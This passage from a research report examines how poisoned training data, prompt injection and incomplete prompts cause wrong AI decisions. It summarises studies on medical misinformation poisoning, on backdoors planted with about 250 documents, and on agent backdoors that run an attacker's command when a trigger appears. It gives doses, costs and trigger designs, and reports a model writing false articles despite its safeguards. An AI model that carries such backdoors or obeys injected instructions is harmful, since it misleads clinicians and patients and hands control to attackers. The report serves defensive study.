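# Poisoned Training Data and Misaligned Prompts as Causes of Wrong AI Decisions

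## Training data, prompts and ordinary model error

Large language models respond to requests with text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Hospitals, courts, research groups and government offices now use these models to advise on decisions and sometimes to make them. Some wrong decisions come from the model's own limits. Others come from data that somebody falsified before the model learned from it or read it, or from instructions that did not match what the person responsible wanted.

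Suppose a doctor asks such a system how much of a blood thinner to give a patient with failing kidneys, and the answer is double the safe dose. The right figure may have appeared so rarely in the training text that the model filled the gap with a plausible number. Somebody may have planted a page with a false figure where the system would find it. Or the hospital's standing instructions may have asked for the usual adult dose and left out kidney function. In each case the doctor sees a drug, a number and a short reason, but the problems need very different fixes. The first needs a better source, the second requires someone to find and remove the page, and the third requires rewriting the instructions.

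### Where outside text reaches a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. Text written by outsiders reaches the model at both stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) might need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. No staff could read that much, so developers rely on automatic filters, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the corpus. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats this as a particular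 worry because an attacker at this stage needs no access to the developer, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the training or deployment process.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a task or style. Fewer people can add or change these examples, among them the developer's staff, the people it pays to write or rate answers, and any company that later adapts the model for its own use. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) identifies outside contractors as a plausible source of poisoned examples.

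Retrieval happens after training, when the system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model as evidence. Anyone who can edit those documents can influence the answer, including a website's owner, the sender of an email, or a colleague with access to a shared folder. These edits take effect at once, but they are easier to undo than false statements learned in training. Deleting a document stops the system from fetching it, while a false statement learned in training stays in the parameters until somebody retrains or edits the model.

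The prompt is all the text a model has in front of it when it answers. The operator writes the standing instructions, or system prompt, and the user writes the request. The rest comes from attached or retrieved material, and the operator usually doesn't know who wrote it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds insiders to this list, who have legitimate access to stored prompts and settings and can change them.

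### Poisoning, backdoors and injection

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model that learns from it or reads it gives the outputs an attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang extend it to document libraries and stored memories. They warn that the term means little unless the writer specifies what was poisoned. The wider sense suits a discussion of wrong decisions, because a false dose in a hospital's document library can do the same harm as one in the pretraining corpus.

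A backdoor is a special case of poisoning in which the attacker plants a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes the attacker's aim as a model that misbehaves reliably when the trigger is present and otherwise keeps its normal behaviour and abilities. A hospital could therefore test a backdoored model on a thousand ordinary questions and find nothing wrong.

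In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. This is possible because language models receive data and instructions together, as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to one that has let attackers insert commands into databases for decades.

A document can carry either kind of attack. A planted page that states a false dose as fact is poisoned data, while one with a hidden instruction to recommend that dose regardless of other evidence is an injection. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands will pass a page that contains only false statements.

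### Misaligned prompts

In this report, a "misaligned prompt" is any prompt that leads a model to a decision the responsible person did not intend. Such a prompt may be badly worded, incomplete or tampered with. The term is not standard.

The nearest established category is the prompt defect. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an error or shortcoming in a prompt that makes the output depart from the user's intent, much as a bug does in a program. Bad wording covers the paper's ambiguous and conflicting instructions, and also prompts based on a wrong guess about what the user wanted. Incomplete prompts lack a requirement or context that the model needed. Tampering includes prompt injection, which the paper also lists as a defect, and secret edits to the system prompt by an insider.

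Incompleteness is the best measured of these. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, gathered 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left out others, and checked how often the outputs of three models met each one. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. In 41.1% of cases, though, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

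Models guessed unstated requirements about format in 70.7% of cases, but the rate was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply in some situations and not others, such as a warning about the weather. This low rate is bad news for medicine and public administration. "Reduce the dose if the kidneys are failing" is a conditional requirement. Writing everything down did not solve the problem, because accuracy could fall by 19% as the list of stated requirements grew. A later version of a model may also stop doing something that an earlier one did without being asked. Yang and colleagues found that large declines after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the more capable ones guessed better, so the exact rates will have changed. An organisation that never wrote its requirement down would still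 have no way of knowing that an updated model no longer met it.

### Why models err without interference

In this report, an ordinary error is a wrong output that arises from the limits of the model or its data when nothing has been tampered with and the prompt is suitable. An induced error is one that would not have occurred without the poisoned data or the misaligned prompt. Researchers mostly study the two separately. Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy outside their scope, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, as mainly a reliability issue rather than a security issue with active attackers.

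In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-developed account of ordinary error. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can act as such a judge. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, so one can count an answer as "valid" when its probability passes a fixed threshold. Test this judge on a mixture, half true statements and half random false ones, and call its rate of mistakes err_judge. The rate at which the model writes errors then has a floor:

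$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is close to zero. If nothing in the training data lets the judge tell the right date from the others, it is wrong almost half the time, and the floor comes close to 100%.

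The result holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. It also predicts which facts models are likely to get wrong. A model can learn grammar and spelling because they follow patterns, but one-off facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. An unusual dose adjustment for a rare combination of illnesses probably appears seldom, if at all, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

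Besides rarity, errors can arise because some models represent a problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models read text in multi-letter chunks. The related model R1, which works through a problem step by step, spelled the word out and got it right. Unfamiliar questions also cause errors, and a model may repeat honest mistakes in its training data. Such mistakes overlap with poisoning, because a false sentence doesn't show why its author wrote it, and a model can learn a typing mistake and a deliberate lie in the same way.

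In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish uncertainty caused by ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. More training or a better source can fill a gap in knowledge, but neither can settle a question that has several valid answers, so the paper recommends that the model abstain in that case. A resulting error is ordinary if the ambiguity is in the case itself, as when a patient's symptoms fit two diagnoses however the prompt is worded. If the operator could have removed the ambiguity with one more sentence, the fault is in the prompt.

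None of this explains why a model states a guess as a fact instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models.

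*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested the argument on four frontier models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered the plain accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42, which would look worse on a leaderboard, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost a point. The researchers also tried telling the models the penalty in advance. With penalties of three and nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

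The theory does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the phrase "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The analysis names missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes, it does not separate them by experiment, so it does not show how much each contributes.

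### Scoring confidence

If a model gave low confidence to its wrong answers, a doctor could check those and trust the rest. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main yardstick. It sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, by their confidence:

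$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For each bin B_m, acc is the share of answers that were right, conf is the average confidence, and |B_m|/N is the bin's share of all answers. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

For example, a model might answer ten questions about drug doses, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. If it gets four of the first five right and two of the second five, its accuracy is 80% and 40%, so it is overconfident by 10 and 20 percentage points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For high-risk uses, the 2017 paper also describes a stricter measure, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

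ECE doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gave all ten answers 60% confidence would have a perfect ECE of zero, because six of the ten are right, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the doctor find the four errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point and also reports a second measure, AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

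The ten answers contain six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. For the model that always gives 60%, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Adding ten points to every confidence in the first example leaves AUROC at 0.71 but worsens ECE from 0.15 to 0.25.

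Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They also report that training after pretraining tends to damage calibration even when it raises accuracy, and warn that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it expresses in words is not. Most users see only the confidence expressed in words. A test on clean data cannot show whether either signal remains reliable after tampering.

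### What makes a process high-stakes

A process is high-stakes when its errors are damaging, hard to reverse or repeated across many people. Kalai and colleagues contrast a model that makes up what an acronym stands for with one that makes up how much weight an elevator can carry. The model may fail in the same way in both cases, but only the error about the elevator can kill someone.

The more harm a wrong answer would do, the surer a system should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point and 90% when it loses nine. A hospital can apply such a rule only if the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

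How easily a wrong decision can be reversed depends largely on what the system may do by itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that text which is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in a system with permission to change a database. A pharmacist can question a printed recommendation, but there is much less time to catch a mistake once the order has gone to an infusion pump.

Software differs most from a single tired professional in how widely it repeats an error. A doctor who misremembers a dose harms that doctor's own patients, while a system prompt that omits kidney function affects every patient whose case passes through it. The error is the same each time, so it does not average out. A fault in the underlying model reaches even more people because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, many applications are built on a small number of such models and can inherit their weaknesses.

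## Medical misinformation in pretraining data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a poisoning attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of pretraining text. A model trained with false medical articles as 0.001% of its tokens was measurably more likely to write harmful text, but it scored about as well as a clean model on standard medical tests.

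### Building the poisoned models

The Pile combines 22 collections of text, from patents to film subtitles. The paper's supplement sorts them by whether peer reviewers, experts or other moderators check the content. Seven have no such checks, including Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages), GitHub and YouTube subtitles. Most of the medical text in The Pile comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. But Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that 27.4% of the medical concepts come from unmoderated sources. The true exposure may be higher, because this figure counts Wikipedia as safe. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the edits to appear in the copies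 that developers download.

Alber's team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, attacked 30 and kept the other 30 for comparison. The team used GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, to write 5,000 false articles on each attacked topic, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The articles imitated real medical papers but contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down a treatment's risks. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, one was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

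The researchers then trained their own models from scratch. They trained one model with 1.3 billion parameters on the unmodified Pile and six others on versions in which 0.5% or 1% of the tokens came from the false articles. At the lower rate, each batch of about a million tokens contained some 5,242 from false articles. To find the smallest harmful share, the researchers switched to false articles about vaccines and reduced their share in steps. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, more than three times as many as the smaller models.

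To measure harm, the researchers had each model continue a few opening words, such as a drug's name followed by "risks", and judged hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. In the vaccine test, five of the ten openings asked about risks, dangers, side effects or what a vaccine may cause, which probably produced more false claims than everyday questions would. The harm rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not measure how often a patient would get a harmful answer.

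### How much harm a small dose did

At the higher doses, the poisoned models produced far more misinformation about the attacked topics than the clean model. To the researchers' surprise, the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about topics that had not been attacked, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. The models may have learned to contradict medical practice in general from thousands of articles that did so. If so, a hospital that suspected tampering with information about one drug would also need to check other medical topics.

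Kowatek also reports that when vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the training text, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information, and at 0.001%, more than 7% were harmful. Cutting the dose tenfold reduced the harm by roughly a third. Some of the remaining harm presumably came from medical misinformation that was already in The Pile before the attack.

The best-documented result at 0.001% comes from an experiment that replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points, because detecting a relative increase of 4.8%, such as from 7% to 7.3% of answers, would require grading tens of thousands of passages, and the team graded hundreds.

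In a physician's commentary on the study, Carew gives the P value as 0.038. If poisoning had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is modest evidence for the study's most quoted number, especially since the team tried several doses and this result comes from the lowest one that reached significance. The results at higher doses are stronger evidence that poisoned pretraining data can cause medical harm.

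Poisoning 0.001% of the training data took 2,000 false articles, which cost US$5 to generate. For LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the researchers estimated that the same share would take 40,000 articles and less than US$100. These costs cover only generating the text. The researchers put it straight into the training batches, whereas a real attacker would have to publish it, wait for a crawler to collect it and get it past the developer's filters.

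Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work for comments on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters. The chance for any given page is therefore

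$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting comments on about 1.5 million pages to get 2,000 texts into the corpus. Software can post that many comments, but the attack would take much more work than a cost of five dollars suggests. Attackers who published their own pages would not need a comment section, but their pages would still have to pass the filters.

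Plain false statements are also hard to remove from training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the signal from planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. A fake medical paper is similarly hard to remove because it reads like the text that developers want to keep.

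### Why medical tests missed the poisoning

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical tests. MedQA has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA has 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA has 500 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. The other two tests come from a broad exam called MMLU and cover clinical knowledge (272 questions) and professional medicine (265 questions).

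One reason is that each test is multiple choice, and the researchers counted as the model's answer whichever option it gave the highest probability. The model never writes any advice, so it could correctly choose the disease that a vaccine prevents and still make up a danger when asked to describe the vaccine.

Poisoning can also go undetected if few of a benchmark's questions cover the affected topic. Suppose 1% of MedQA's questions, about 13, concern vaccines, and poisoning makes the model get all of them wrong. Its score falls by at most one percentage point. On a test with 272 questions, the margin of error is five or six points either way, so a one-point drop would go unnoticed.

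The small size of the models may also have helped hide the damage. A model with 1.3 billion parameters probably does little better than guessing on a licensing exam, so its score has little room to fall. Larger models would show losses more clearly, but only on questions that touch the planted claims. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar pattern from a different attack, which planted false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's parameters. The method was tested on 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

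A high score on these tests is evidence of broad medical knowledge, but it cannot show that a model is free of planted falsehoods or that its written advice is safe. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide to clinical oversight, concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main safety signal. It recommends that developers and health systems also test for planted misinformation and compare outputs with biomedical knowledge bases.

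### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". They used BIOS, a graph that software had compiled from PubMed papers, and reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

The check works in four steps:

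1. GPT-4 reads the answer and lists its medical claims as triplets.
2. A smaller language model turns each concept and relation into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The program uses these to find the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the resulting triplet in the graph. If it isn't there, the program treats the claim as false and flags the passage.
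4. For a negative claim, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no triplet saying that aspirin may treat it.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a figure known as its sensitivity or recall. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, which is its precision. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.803 \times 0.919}{0.803 + 0.919} \approx 0.857$$

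F1 leaves out the harmless passages that a check correctly lets through, and here they matter a great deal. The supplement also gives the overall accuracy, 78.1%, which makes it possible to work out the rate of false alarms. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. Every error is either a missed harmful passage or a false alarm, so

$$0.081h + 0.919h \times \frac{0.197}{0.803} = 1 - 0.781$$

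This gives an h of about 0.71. False alarms then make up 16.1% of all passages and harmless passages make up 28.5%, so the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

In ordinary use, far fewer than 71% of answers would be harmful. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful and the check performed as it did in the test, it would catch 64 of them but also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless ones. Only one flag in nine would be correct, and a busy doctor would soon stop reading the warnings. Much of the problem may come from how GPT-4 extracts claims. When claims are extracted by hand, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 22%, though for a different mix of passages.

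Gaps in the graph also cause false alarms. The team tried UMLS, a large medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, which contained only about 11% of the true relations in the test. Sensitivity rose to 94.5%, mainly because the check flagged nearly everything. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) tested the effect of coverage by running one checker with two graphs, which covered 62.7% and 94.2% of the medical terms in its tests. The measured hallucination rate differed by 9 percentage points between them.

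No graph can avoid gaps in new knowledge. A correct statement about a drug approved last month has no match until somebody adds one. *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?* (2025) examines whether language models could fill such gaps, and warns that using them this way brings significant risks. For instance, a poisoned model might add its false claims to the graph meant to catch them.

Some harmful answers would pass even with a complete graph. The relations listed in the supplement include treatment, causes, diagnosis and side effects, but not doses, so an answer that recommended the right blood thinner at double the safe dose could pass. An answer that left out a vital warning could also pass, because an omission produces no triplet to look up. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to skip vague claims, which can still be dangerous.

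### Safety training and the misinformation already online

The study used one dataset and small models that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The team tried to repair the damage by telling a poisoned model to keep to the best evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced harmful text. The first two had little chance of working because, as the team acknowledges in the supplement, the models had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents.

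Later training does not necessarily remove a planted falsehood. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, some of it meant to make false comparisons seem true, such as California being larger than Texas. The effect of these comparisons was still measurable after they fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe. However, the proportion of poison was a hundred times the lowest one in the medical study.

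Graf and colleagues tested the same dose of 0.001%, using text that favoured one company over another, including the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 11.2 points to 2.3. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, and the largest kept less than 15%.

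Instruction tuning would therefore probably have weakened the effect in the medical study too. The size of this reduction is uncertain because a preference between brands is not a medical fact and neither experiment graded medical advice for harm.

It is also unclear whether the effect of false documents depends on their number or on their share of the text. About 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, but this may not hold for false claims about vaccines, because the corpus contains many true claims that contradict them and nothing that contradicts a rare trigger phrase.

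In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) studied 12 disputed medical claims in three open training corpora, with no attacker involved. They found evidence that a model's tendency to repeat a claim tracked the proportion of documents supporting it better than the raw number. In Dolma, one of the corpora, 66% of the documents that took a side supported magnet therapy for arthritis, and 61% supported the claim that fluoride causes cancer. None of the three models with open training data denied either claim.

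Jia and colleagues estimate that Dolma, which has 2.3 trillion tokens, already contains about 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism, slightly more than the 40,000 articles in the attack estimate for LLaMA 2. An attacker at the 0.001% level would be adding to misinformation that ordinary data collection had already brought in, and a developer who removed only deliberate fakes would leave the older falsehoods in place.

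The wording of a question also affects whether models repeat such claims. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported it. The figure rose to 31% when the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" A patient who has already read the false claim is likely to ask a question that assumes it.

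A test on the live web shows that a few planted texts may be enough to mislead a chatbot, though these texts probably did not work through pretraining. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two fake research papers about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. At least one of the papers stated that it was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said blue light caused it.

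In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she had expected the blog posts to be too few to have any effect. A peer-reviewed article later cited the invented condition, which made it look even more credible. She presents the case as a lesson about training data, but also notes that chatbots draw on the internet in real time. Live search is the likelier explanation, because a few weeks is very little time for new pages to be crawled, used in training and reflected in a released model.

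## Hidden triggers planted with a few hundred documents

The false articles in the medical study competed with honest documents on the same subjects. A backdoor mostly avoids this competition because the attacker ties the planted behaviour to a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary text. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

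### How a model learns a trigger

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a text, and the training process then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. A few hundred planted documents barely change the prediction after a common phrase such as "the patient was", because millions of other examples also shape it. But those documents may be the only examples in the training data of what follows a string of characters that nobody else uses.

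Suppose the attacker's text follows a phrase in k planted documents, and other text follows it in c clean documents. A model that only counted would give the attacker's text a probability of k/(k + c). For a rare trigger, c is close to zero, so the probability is close to 1 however large the corpus is. For a claim about vaccines, c grows with the corpus. With 250 planted documents and 10,000 clean ones, the attacker's text would have a probability of 2.4%, and ten times as many clean documents would cut that to 0.25%.

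Real models do more than count examples. They need several examples to learn a new pattern, and they also apply what they learned from similar text. But the contrast between a trigger and a medical claim should still hold.

The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent because every clean document trains it to do so. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the paper on the October 2025 study, also reports tests with phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after poisoning, some of these phrases set off the planted behaviour too. With more clean training, the model soon stopped reacting to them, while its response to the real trigger faded only slowly. A tester would then have to try almost the exact phrase to find the backdoor.

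### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work found makes the best use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

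The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose it because they could measure it while pretraining was still going on, whereas a backdoor that inserts flaws into computer code, for instance, shows up reliably only after fine-tuning. The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

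Here n is the number of tokens in the output and p_i is the probability of the i-th token. A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. A rise of 50 meant visibly worse text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

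With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. Charts published by Anthropic suggest this was because the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond to the trigger only after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model needed more.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model read about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

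$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. That is about a sixth of the lowest share in the medical study. In the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the text, about 22 times as much, yet the attack worked on both models. Earlier experiments were based on the assumption that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

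Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out as the whole explanation, because model size was fixed in those runs and the models still learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents.

The team also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to plant a trigger that made it switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into one batch, the group of texts a model learns from in a single step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps with poisoned examples before it learns the trigger.

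Fine-tuning gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. That is 5% to 9% of the smaller dataset and less than 0.1% of the larger one. Adding clean examples to a suspect dataset may therefore do little to prevent the attack.

### Harder behaviours and later training

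Gibberish output does little harm in a high-stakes process because everyone can see that something is wrong. A backdoor that changed a dose or approved a payment would be far more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay nearly constant for more complex behaviour or larger models.

The main experiments also stopped at pretraining, but commercial models go through much more training before anyone uses them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a smaller test in an appendix, using models that had learned to switch to German. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned these models on examples in which German questions received English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo and almost to zero on the Pythia model. But the test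 favours the defender, because the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted might have no examples that counter it.

Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune (2025) that there was preliminary evidence that further training on curated, clean data weakens such attacks. He also warned, "Defenders should stop assuming the data set size is enough to protect them".

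*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested a harder planted behaviour, which was to run a command that hands control to the attacker, and a full course of later training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer.

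In one version of the backdoor, the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. In the other, it was a file path containing a company's name, ordinary text that the targeted organisation's own computers would supply. The figures below give the share of test requests on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. They are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

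| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any hit in 32 attempts as a success makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on one request. A 92.7% success rate could mean that as few as 8% of single attempts work. That would still be serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

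Clean fine-tuning did not remove this backdoor. The attack's success rate was low right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It rose to 92.0% for the ordinary-text trigger after the first stage of fine-tuning, and the two later stages barely changed it. A developer who tested the model before fine-tuning would have found little. Ordinary tests afterwards would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without the trigger. The ordinary-text trigger also worked with file paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents, so blocking a list of known paths would not have stopped it.

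This attack used far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor did, about 500,000 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, still ten times the number in the 2025 result, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. An intermediate dose gave a lower rate, 0.8%, so single runs at these doses are noisy. The researchers did not test lower doses with the ordinary-text trigger, which would be the more worrying case.

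The larger agents were also more vulnerable, whereas Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences between companies faded more in larger models after fine-tuning. Competition from clean text may again be the reason, but neither experiment tested this. The largest model in either experiment had only 4 billion parameters.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was already the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on other people's web pages, planting 250 texts would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

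### PoisonForge: one task in a fine-tuned model

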